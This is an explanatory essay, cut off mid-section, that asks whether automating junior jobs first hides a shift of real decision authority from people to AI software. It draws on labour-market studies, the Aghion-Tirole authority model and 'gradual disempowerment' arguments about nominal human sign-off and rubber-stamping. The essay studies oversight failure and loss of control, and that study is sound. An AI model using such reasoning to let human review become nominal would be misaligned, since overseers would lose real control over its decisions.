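# Does automating junior jobs first hide the loss of human control?

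## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Bottom-up automation means replacing the work of junior and frontline staff before that of managers and executives. For example, an imaginary insurance company's claims department used to have a head and twelve assistants, who read the files, telephoned claimants, worked out what the policy allowed and wrote a recommendation for each case. The assistants have left, and instead of hiring new ones, the company uses software to read the files and draft the recommendations, with reasons and a payment figure. The head still signs every recommendation, and the organisation chart still shows the same person in charge of claims, reporting to the same director.

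The head may still weigh each case, perhaps with better preparation than the assistants ever gave. Or the head may have time only to sign two hundred drafts a day, in which case the software settles most claims under a human name. The chart and the signatures look the same either way, which makes it hard for a board member, a regulator or a works council (the body that represents employees in many European firms) to judge from outside who is deciding. It is harder still if, as some writers expect, AI spreads through organisations from the bottom up and reaches the people who sign only at the end.

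### Tasks, discretion and authority

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as checking an insurance claim against the policy's exclusions. Software can take over several of a job's tasks while the job survives. Task exposure is an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and a high figure does not show that an employer has replaced anyone. Estimates can vary greatly with the method of counting. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025) contrasts two older estimates of automation risk. Frey and Osborne put 47% of US jobs at high risk in 2017, while Arntz and colleagues had estimated 9% in 2016 by accounting for the different tasks that people in the same occupation do.

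Discretion is a person's or system's freedom to choose between options that the rules allow. An assistant who must pay a fixed sum for a cracked windscreen has no discretion, while one who must pay "reasonable" repair costs has a good deal. If software takes over only the windscreen payments, the company has automated some work without giving the software any discretion.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Often one person holds the formal authority and another the real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. In the paper's model, a poorly informed superior does best to approve her subordinate's proposal, because she might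 pick something worse herself.

They were writing about people, and their point applies to the claims department before any software arrived. A head who signed what twelve assistants prepared may never have had much real authority over routine claims, because the assistants had it. Automation could then leave the head as powerful as before and still shift many choices from people to software. An investigator who asked only whether the head had lost power would miss that shift. The choices may also have gone to other people, such as the supplier's engineers who set the threshold above which the software recommends rejection. The insurer should know about that, but it is a different problem from a loss of human control.

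Real authority can also lie in preparing a decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a 2026 framework for research teams that include AI systems, argues that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives are presented can shape a decision without having the right to give final approval. A claims head who sees the options "pay £1,200" and "reject" on the screen will probably not think of sending someone to look at the roof.

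The reviewer is the person who must approve, change or reject a system's recommendation. Approval is nominal when the reviewer lacks the knowledge, time or power to decide otherwise. Sources agree fairly well on what a reviewer needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe "fictional human oversight" and reviewers who lack time, evidence or authority, but their perspective piece does not estimate how common such reviewers are.

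The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has gone further and drafted a test. It applies to significant decisions about individuals, and it separates those that software takes alone from those with "meaningful human involvement". Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
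- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The draft requires this every time, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The legal test does not cover decisions such as which warehouse to close, but the list describes well enough what nominal approval lacks.

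Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, direct, monitor, rate, reward or dismiss workers. The survey behind the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* covered fifteen uses, including allocating schedules, tracking location, setting targets and penalizing poor performance. Not all of these tools use AI. They are useful evidence because they take over choices that managers used to make, in workplaces that researchers can study now. They also don't fit the idea that automation starts with junior jobs, because they replace part of the manager's job while the frontline staff stay.

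### Pyramid replacement

The bottom-up picture has a detailed statement in a set of essays from April 2025. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, call the process "pyramid replacement", after the shape of a large firm's organisation chart. They begin from a contrast with laptops. A laptop made an analyst more productive, but no company could hand a laptop a task in plain English, so it still needed the analyst. They then imagine an AI system in 2030 that completes any task 20% faster and 10% better than a junior employee, for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. Most firms, they expect, would neither ignore such a system nor dismiss everybody at once. They would hire fewer people and see how it went, and competition would do the rest. The process has six stages:

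1. Companies hire fewer entry-level employees. Nobody has to lose a job.
2. Entry-level hiring ends, and hiring into the junior posts just above it shrinks fast.
3. The entry-level layer disappears, in some firms through layoffs that a recession or a bad quarter sets off. Most managers now manage more AI systems than people, and automation begins to reach management itself.
4. AI performs almost all roles in the company.
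5. Only the top executives (the "C-suite") remain, and their work is to direct a very large number of AI agents.
6. In a small number of firms the board concludes that the executives, too, are less capable than the software, and no human manages the company from day to day.

In a footnote to the fifth stage, Drago and Laine remark that keeping only the C-suite is a natural decision when the C-suite is making it. If so, executives would outlast everyone else partly because they have the formal authority to dismiss people, and the fact that they kept their jobs would be poor evidence that their work is hard to automate or that they still do it.

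Drago and Laine limit their forecast to medium-to-large white-collar firms, because they think robotics is further off and because small businesses have less clearly defined roles. Progress would be uneven. Software engineers may be replaced before others of the same seniority, and each function of a company may have its own pyramid. Regulation, unions, high costs, sceptical leaders, weak competition or the absence of a downturn could slow the whole process. Senior people whose work depends on prestige or personal relations may keep their jobs for longer. Drago and Laine call the sixth stage their most speculative, and suggest that long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years. The whole sequence is a projection from incentives and from what AI systems could do by early 2025, and it describes a default course that policy or technology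 could change.

None of the six stages involves concealment. At the fifth, the executives are giving direction, and Drago and Laine treat that direction as real. They worry about everyone else, whom companies and states would no longer need. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes closer to describing a gradual loss of control inside firms. In its account, automation displaces workers, AI decision-makers then replace human managers because firms that refused them would fall behind, and people lose control through small decisions that each save time or money. Even then, an outsider could see that the managers had been replaced.

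### Why institutions have needed people

The other half of the claim comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which is about whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, boycotting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, it argues, is that these systems have never been able to run without human labour and judgement. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and an educated workforce, so they had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily disregard them.

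Under this argument, once an institution no longer needs people, its success no longer depends on whether they do well. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Firms and states that keep humans closely involved fall behind those that do not, and each decision to adopt AI makes sense to whoever makes it.

Kulveit and colleagues find some of this human influence low in the hierarchy. Officials use discretion in applying the letter of the law, and members of the security forces can question or refuse an order. The claims assistant has a smaller version of this power. If she thinks a new rule is cheating widows, she can complain, work slowly or talk to a journalist. If software takes over her work, the insurer loses a check that never appeared on its organization chart, even though all its managers remain.

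The paper comes close to describing a hidden shift in two places. According to the first passage, strong growth and apparent prosperity could mask a decline in people's economic influence. According to the second, politicians might ostensibly make the decisions while relying on AI to advise them on what to legislate, draft the laws, and even tell them what the law is, so that humans would hold sovereignty only nominally. Both passages concern economies and states, and neither depends on whether junior or senior jobs are automated first.

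The reply *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that such a handover would be bad. It argues that AI which shares human aims could make better decisions than flawed and selfish people do, and could even increase their effective control of events. That may be right, but a board that wants to hand over its decisions still has to know when it has done so. Writers on AI also use the phrase "loss of control" in conflicting ways, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) documents. For a single organisation, a narrow definition is enough: people have lost control of a class of decisions when real authority over those decisions has passed to software, even if a person still signs them.

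### The claim in four links

Neither Drago and Laine nor Kulveit and colleagues argue that automating junior jobs first hides the loss of human control. That is an inference from the two together. Drago and Laine supply an order in which the people at the top go last, and Kulveit and colleagues supply the thought that humans can stay in charge in name only. Put together, they suggest that familiar names would go on appearing under decisions that software was making. For the inference to hold, four things have to be true:

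1. Junior work goes first.
2. Real authority moves from people to software as that work goes.
3. Titles and signatures do not show the move.
4. Another order of automation would have made the move more visible.

It is disputed whether junior jobs are automated first. Evidence on whether AI has reduced junior employment is mixed, and *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) finds that what junior workers do matters as well as their rank. A theoretical model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) predicts that, under certain conditions, middle managers are replaced before both line workers and executives. Middle managers cost enough to be worth replacing, and their reporting, monitoring and scheduling are comparatively easy to automate. Executives last longer because compliance and reputational risks matter most at the top. The claim might therefore hold in an altered form even if juniors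 are not replaced first. It requires only that the people who sign decisions stay while the people who prepare them leave, which can also happen when a firm loses its middle managers.

Whether authority moves with the work depends on how much discretion the work involved and on what the head does next. Twelve assistants who only typed figures into a form had no real authority, so automating their work transfers none. A head who no longer supervises a dozen people might also read the files properly for the first time.

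There is already some evidence about titles and signatures from recruitment. Most of the employers described in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* thought that their automated tools only supported human decisions, since hiring managers reviewed the scores and picked the candidates. The ICO's evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making decisions alone. In one case study, a manager whose training said to review every score concentrated on the "green" candidates and only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. A log of who clicked "reject" would show the manager's name each time. But the hiring manager was still in post, and nothing in the case depended on an earlier loss of junior staff, so nominal approval can evidently arise without bottom-up automation.

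This makes the comparison with other orders of automation the hardest part of the claim to establish. United Nations University's *AI Organizations Without Managers* gives one example in the claim's favour. It describes a digital-payments company that cut its workforce by nearly 40%, abolished the titles of vice president, director and manager, and named an AI system as the replacement for its management chain. The change was obvious without an audit, but the company had chosen to announce it. A fictional history, *Looking back from 2041*, imagines management automated while human boards and some human workers remain. In all but two small countries in the story, the law still requires a human board, and several jurisdictions also require human company officers, but the people who nominally fill these posts increasingly use AI to do much or all of their work. The story is not evidence of how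 often this would happen, but the claim has to account for the possibility that people may keep posts in name where law or custom requires a human, whatever order the jobs are automated in.

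## Finding out which jobs and tasks are automated first

Researchers have studied the first of the four links, that junior work is automated first, far more than the others. Their results conflict, partly because they measure different things. Some studies estimate what AI could do, some count job advertisements, and others count people on payrolls. Headlines about jobs lost to AI can be based on any of these.

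| Record | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Tasks that AI could do or speed up | Whether any employer uses AI for them |
| Job advertisements | Posts an employer wants to fill, and the tasks in them | Whether anyone got the job, and who already works there |
| Payroll records | People in work, by age and occupation | Often their rank, and how their tasks change |
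| Online résumés | Job titles and employers over time | People without a profile, and most changes in tasks |
| Unemployment figures | People looking for work | Graduates who settled for a different job |
| Surveys of managers | What managers intend or expect | What they go on to do |
| Logs of AI use | What people ask AI for | Who made the decision afterwards |

To establish which job ranks are automated first, an investigator has to track several ranks over the same period and then rule out other reasons why one of them shrank. Economists disagree mostly about the second step.

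### Splitting jobs into tasks

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed studying which tasks computers take over, rather than which jobs. Computers could replace people in tasks with rules a programmer could write down, such as bookkeeping, but made people more productive in tasks where nobody could write down the rules, such as solving an unfamiliar problem or persuading a client. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built this into a general model in which a firm gives each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also lowers costs, which can raise demand for the tasks they keep.

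Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, apply the model to rank. They line up a firm's tasks from the simplest to the most complex. Juniors do everything up to a certain point on the line, and seniors do the rest. AI then takes over the simplest tasks and makes people faster at the others, juniors most of all. The amount of junior labour the firm needs changes in three ways:

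*change in junior hours = − hours on tasks AI takes over ± change in hours on tasks juniors keep + hours on tasks juniors take from seniors*

Suppose the assistants in the imaginary claims department need 100 hours for a batch of files. Software takes over tasks that used 30 of those hours and makes the assistants 25% more productive at the rest, so the remaining 70 hours of work now takes 56. The department head also gives them some harder tasks that take another 10 hours. The department now needs only 66 hours of junior work, even though each assistant is more productive. AI can therefore help novices most in experiments while firms hire fewer of them.

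The middle term can also be positive. Its sign depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the firm can use more of one task in place of another. The hours on a task that juniors keep are multiplied by ρ(1 + δ)^(σ − 1), where δ is the productivity gain and ρ, which is at most 1, reflects the firm's lower costs. If the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions, σ is close to 0 and ρ close to 1, and the factor is 1/1.25, or 0.8, as in the example. When σ is above 1, higher productivity pushes up the demand for juniors. The model holds the firm's output fixed, so it leaves out the assistants an insurer might hire if cheaper claims handling brought in more customers.

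The model assumes that AI starts with the simplest tasks and stops before it reaches the seniors' tasks, so it can't be used to find out which jobs are automated first. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this assumption a simplification and look for evidence by matching the wording of 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. After 2023, firms that had adopted generative AI increasingly left tasks exposed to AI out of their junior advertisements, with no similar change in the senior ones. There was little sign of senior tasks moving down to juniors, so the third term in the equation may be small in practice.

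### Exposure by rank

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US Labor Department database with about 19,000 task descriptions for more than 900 occupations. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the most widely used method in 2024. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half without loss of quality. In the version that most later studies use, a task scores 1 if the language model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores. For example, if a claims assistant has ten equally important tasks, and four score 1, two score 0.5 and the rest score 0, the occupation's exposure is 0.5.

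*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) lists management, science and engineering among the groups most exposed to automation, and construction, agriculture and maintenance as the least exposed. For the index, three AI models rated the O*NET tasks on four properties, including how much training data exists and how much of the skill is tacit, meaning hard to put into words.

An occupational score gives a trainee and a partner the same number if they share an occupation code. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by individually scoring 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. Senior jobs were on average more exposed than junior or intermediate ones. Senior hiring also adjusted earlier, mainly because employers shifted their advertisements towards less exposed jobs.

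If exposure alone decided the order, junior jobs would not be automated first. But if AI halves the time a company's chief executive and twelve assistants spend on drafting, the company can manage with fewer assistants, while it still needs a chief executive. The exposure scores also leave out whether a firm trusts the software, what it costs to install and who would answer for a mistake. Both comparisons group executives with other managers or senior staff, so they do not show whether a chief executive's work is less exposed than a department head's.

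Different indices can rank the same jobs very differently. Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but two older indices, one built from patents and the other from AI benchmarks, correlate at only 0.31 with each other. Schaal's index correlates negatively with three indices that predate large language models. A board member who gets a ranking of "jobs at risk" from a consultant should ask which index it uses and how old its task list is, because O*NET surveys each occupation again only about every five years.

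Jobs can also change under the same title. Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the fall in average exposure since the third quarter of 2023 to employers advertising a different mix of jobs, 39.5% to changes in the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest to the two happening together. Counting advertisements by title would miss much of the change in tasks. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which draws on 750 million Chinese job advertisements, attributes the shift there mainly to a different mix of occupations and less to changes in tasks within each occupation. The difference between the two results may come from the countries or the methods. A proper test would need records of the same tasks within the same jobs over time, and Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, conclude that these do not yet exist at scale.

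### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known employment evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and looked at each age group separately.

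Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

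Employers produced this gap by hiring less. Young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than others their age. Drago and Laine's first stage would look much like this. The pattern also depended on how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a measure from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands a task over or works on it with the model. Occupations one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over had about 10% lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, and this association weakened with age. Working with the model was associated with slightly higher employment among people over 40.

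*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found a similar age pattern in US survey data. A one standard deviation larger increase in AI exposure was associated with a fall of about 8% in the number of workers under 30, while the numbers of workers aged 30 to 49 and 50 to 64 barely changed. The number of college graduates aged 30 to 49 rose.

However, age only roughly indicates rank, and exposure only roughly indicates what employers do with AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger measure both more directly, using online résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its own work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up under 4% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs.

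Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept to its earlier trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a gap of about the same size when they compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hit the whole firm, such as a lost contract. The decline came mostly from slower hiring.

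The résumé data have seven ranks, and the study counts the lowest two as junior and everyone from associates to senior executives as senior. It can therefore show that juniors lost ground to everyone else, but not that the rest of the bottom-up sequence will follow, with managers automated next and executives last. A payroll study that sorts people by age can't show this either.

Junior employment also began to fall surprisingly early, within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have reorganised much work around it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected to automate soon, although they cannot test this with their data. If so, some junior posts disappeared before any software did the work, and the remaining staff presumably did it in the meantime. If the employers expected too much of AI, the posts may come back.

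### Complex and simple junior work

An experiment published in November 2026, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* by Vincent Rost and Fabian Stephany, comes closer to how managers make the choice. It surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Each manager imagined that their firm had a lasting need for more capacity in entry-level work. A randomly chosen 730 read that the tasks were standardised, such as maintaining data or answering recurring enquiries. The other 705 read that the tasks needed judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a junior, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

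The average for standardised tasks was 3.2, and complexity lowered it by 0.54 points. This effect did not clearly differ between large and small firms or between heavy and light users of AI. Managers also rated human review of the results as more important for complex tasks, but only by 0.15 points, since they already rated it at 4.3 for the simple ones.

This supports the task approach, because managers distinguished between two kinds of junior work. Employers may therefore automate simple work before complex work within a rank, as well as lower ranks before higher ones. The experiment described only entry-level work, so it does not compare a junior's tasks with a manager's. It also measured managers' answers to a hypothetical case.

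Before the experiment, most of the same managers said they expected AI to have no effect on their hiring of entry-level or experienced staff over the next two years. For entry-level staff, 31% expected to hire fewer and 5.5% to hire more. For experienced staff, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10% to hire more. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to work with AI, but their data did not support this. More managers expected cuts than increases at both levels, and the gap was wider for entry-level staff. Firms with falling revenue were the most likely to expect AI to reduce their hiring, which suggests that some may be describing ordinary savings as an effect of AI.

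### Other explanations for the fall

Many economists accept that hiring of young people has slowed in exposed occupations but doubt that AI is the main reason, partly because of the timing. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT, and they attribute it to broader economic forces. Both work for Google, which sells AI, but this does not affect the dates. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also dates the start of the decline to early 2022, when technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring boom. It adds that Hosseini and Lichtinger's own totals show junior employment flattening relative to senior employment from mid-2022.

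Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that the trends differed before ChatGPT. In their data, during the pandemic, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points, to well below its 2018 and 2019 level. If the fall were only a correction after the boom, it should have stopped at that level, which it reached in late 2022. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the estimate.

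A second group of findings casts doubt on whether juniors fared worse at all. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, found that US job advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Ando and colleagues, cited by Rost and Stephany, studied 110 economies and found that advertisements fell in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT, but not significantly more for junior posts. Advertisements and payrolls can diverge if, for example, experienced applicants win the junior posts in a weak market. Still, if jobs were automated strictly from the most junior upwards, both should show juniors faring worse.

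Remote work is perhaps the most serious rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Jobs that AI can help with tend to be ones people can do from home, and employers may be less willing to train a beginner over video calls. When Lambert and Schindler analyzed both factors together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

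Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of juniors among new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and judged seniority by job title instead of age. The two explanations may also overlap. The Forked Lightning essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic turned routine office work into separate digital packages, which AI could then take over. If so, remote work would be one of the ways AI reached junior jobs.

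The payroll result weakens most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, which cuts the gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 18 to 9 percentage points. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. AI may also replace what people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample, which over-represents large firms.

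The unemployment rate for new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute. Rost and Stephany report that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US graduates. These findings can both be true if unemployment rose for other people too. Neither shows what happened to entry-level jobs, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed.

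Evidence from Europe is also mixed. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, Lodefalk and colleagues found that Swedish employers reduced employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to employment records. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that they found limited immediate effects on earnings or employment.

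The US evidence suggests that entry-level hiring has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. AI probably explains part of the fall, because it has continued since interest rates came down and is steepest where people hand whole tasks to AI. We don't yet know how large that part is. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the payroll series with current figures.

### Cuts in the middle

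Cuts to middle management do not fit well with the idea that automation starts with junior jobs. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, in which about 41% said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year. The internet company Cloudflare cut about a fifth of its workforce while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, described the vast majority of those who left as "measurers", meaning middle managers and people in finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition. The company kept its engineers, although AI writes code well.

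The cuts fit the prediction in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* that middle managers may be replaced first. AI agents can now do much of their coordinating work, and algorithmic management already does much of their supervising.

The survey figure counts employees who noticed a cut, so many employees at a large company may be reporting the same one. It doesn't show how many managers left or whether AI played a part. Companies removed management layers long before AI, and Goldman describes the trend as far from mainstream, with the biggest changes at technology companies. The figure is still evidence against a strict order in which each layer is cut only after the one below it, because some firms seem to be losing entry-level workers and middle managers in the same period, while those at the top stay.

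A board or works council can find out which jobs and tasks were automated first in its own organisation better than any of these studies could. The personnel department knows every post by grade and can list hires, departures and promotions for each quarter since about 2018, which covers both the boom and the years before the pandemic. The board also needs to know when each AI tool came into use, which tasks it took over, and when the company moved work abroad, allowed remote work or froze its budget. The list should show hires and departures separately, because a team that shrinks only as people retire can look stable for years.

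### Losing a post and handing over a decision

Even a perfect list of the jobs that disappeared would not show whose judgement people had handed to software, because that can happen in a different order from the job losses.

At the imaginary insurer, the last claims assistant leaves in March, and the personnel records show a junior post lost. The head keeps reading every file until September, then starts accepting the software's drafts unread. Real authority over those claims passes to the software in September, but the personnel records don't change that month. Or suppose the chief executive has been asking an AI system since January which regional offices to expand, and has followed its answer each time. In that case, delegation began at the top two months before the assistant left, and the company still employs the chief executive.

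The opposite error is also possible, because a firm that stops hiring juniors in the expectation that AI will do their work has fewer juniors but has not yet delegated anything. Data on how managers use AI are more relevant to the question about decisions than any employment study. The German survey was sent to chief executives, and in an earlier wave about 73% of those who answered were chief executives or members of the executive board. In 2026, 67% of respondents used AI daily or several times a week. After allowing for other differences, these frequent users were also more willing to use AI in place of a junior, by 0.39 points on the five-point scale. People at the top of these firms therefore already use AI a great deal while keeping their posts. Respondents were not asked what they used it for, which could be anything from correcting the grammar of a letter to choosing a supplier.

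Hosseini and Lichtinger used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to compare tasks typical of junior and senior occupations. People tended to hand junior tasks over to the model and to work with it on senior ones. That would fit software taking over juniors' tasks while senior people keep their judgement, but the data record only the type of task and the style of the conversation, not the user's rank or what the user did next. For example, a finance director might spend an hour with Claude comparing three companies to buy, and then buy the one Claude preferred. The conversation would probably count as joint work, and the log would look the same whether she had improved her own judgement or adopted Claude's.

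## How a manager can keep the right to decide and lose the decision

A finance director who buys the company that Claude ranked first has formal authority over the purchase. Whether she also has real authority depends on what she knew when she signed. Aghion and Tirole built their 1997 model on this distinction. It explains how a manager can give up most of her decisions while keeping the right to make them, and why this may be sensible.

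### The model

A manager and a subordinate face several options, such as different ways to settle a claim, and at first neither knows which is best. Both look into it. The manager finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The manager has the formal authority and can overrule him whenever she likes. Three things can happen:

- With probability E, the manager knows the options and picks the one she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes.
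- With probability (1 − E)e, only the subordinate knows. He proposes the option he likes best, and she approves it.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows and nothing happens.

When only the subordinate knows, he has the real authority. She approves because some options are so bad that a blind choice would on average be worse than doing nothing, while his proposal is on average worth something to her. Her payoff is therefore

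*EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)*

B is the value of the best option to the manager. Congruence, written α, is the probability that the option the subordinate prefers is also the one she would choose if she knew what he knows. In this simplest version, one option is worth B to her and the only other serious one is worth nothing. The last term, g(E), is the time and effort she spends finding out. It rises more and more steeply with E, so it is never worthwhile for her to become certain about everything.

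The model assumes that the subordinate's favourite option never actually harms the manager. If it might, she can still use her formal authority without knowing which option is harmful, by making him prove that his proposal isn't. That only works if he has evidence she can check.

### Software in the subordinate's place

Suppose that in the imaginary claims department B is 1, the payoff from settling every claim in the best way. With the assistants, the head works out 60% of claims for herself and the assistants work out half. Congruence is 0.7, because some assistants would rather pay a doubtful claim than argue about it. The company then replaces them with software that works out 95% of claims and has a congruence of 0.9. The head now works out only 10% of claims for herself.

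| | Assistants | Software, α = 0.9 | Software, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head finds out for herself (E) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Subordinate finds out (e) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Subordinate decides, (1 − E)e | 0.20 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Payoff before effort costs | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The first payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, and the second is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9. The subordinate's chance of deciding more than quadruples, and the payoff rises. Fewer claims get stuck because the share in which neither side knows the answer falls from 20% to 4.5%. The customers, the director and the head all have reason to be pleased, so nobody complains that the head now decides little.

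In the last column the software is just as thorough, but its recommendations match the head's informed choice no more often than the assistants' did. The payoff falls to about 0.70, lower than before the software arrived. The software improves results only if α is above about 0.75, and the head can't tell whether it is from the number of drafts she signs.

### Why the head stops reading

In the model, the head reads until the benefit of reading a little more, (1 − αe)B, equals the extra cost. The benefit is small when the subordinate nearly always has a good answer, because her reading then rarely changes anything. It was 0.65 with the assistants and is about 0.15 with the better software. If reading costs her 0.54E², her best choice of E was 0.6 with the assistants and is now about 0.13. She reads less because her reading is worth less, not because anyone has deceived her or she has become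 lazy.

If α is really 0.7, the benefit is about 0.34, and she should work out 31% of the claims herself. That would raise the payoff, before subtracting her effort, to 0.77. A head who still works out only 10% either trusts the software too much or has no time.

She may not mind, though. Her net benefit, after subtracting her effort, was 0.55 with the assistants and is 0.69 even with the worse software, because she saves so much reading, while the company gets the worse claims handling.

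*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest. In its illustrative example, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%, and a failure does twice as much harm to the institution as to the worker. A worker who finds the task fairly tiring (2 on the paper's scale) and is bad at spotting the AI's errors raises her own payoff from 2.5 to 3.1 by handing the task over unchecked, but lowers the institution's from 6.9 to 4.9. The model also predicts sudden shifts in delegation. A worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best to delegate all of them or none, and a slight improvement in the software can switch her from one to the other. A board that watches for a gradual decline in oversight may therefore miss the change.

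Some experimental evidence suggests that people read less when the software is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately. Those with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés and, according to a summary by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, tended not to select the recommended candidate automatically. This is close to the last column of the table, with better software and worse results, although a one-off task for hired recruiters differs from a claims head's daily work.

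Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) apply the same logic in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* and put the AI on the manager's side, where it can overrule a human employee. The employee then makes less effort because the AI often decides, so the firm may do better with a less capable AI, or with none. In their simplest case, with an employee whose α is 0.7, an AI with the final say lowers the firm's payoff unless it finds the best option more than 57% of the time.

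### Overload, urgency and several superiors

Aghion and Tirole list several things that move real authority to a subordinate while the manager keeps the formal right to decide. Of these, overload is probably the one that AI strengthens most. In their model, the effort of reading one more file depends on how much the manager is already reading for all her subordinates. Twelve assistants can write only so many recommendations in a day, but software has no such limit. A manager who reviews 200 drafts in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving each decision individually as the strongest form of human control, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions.

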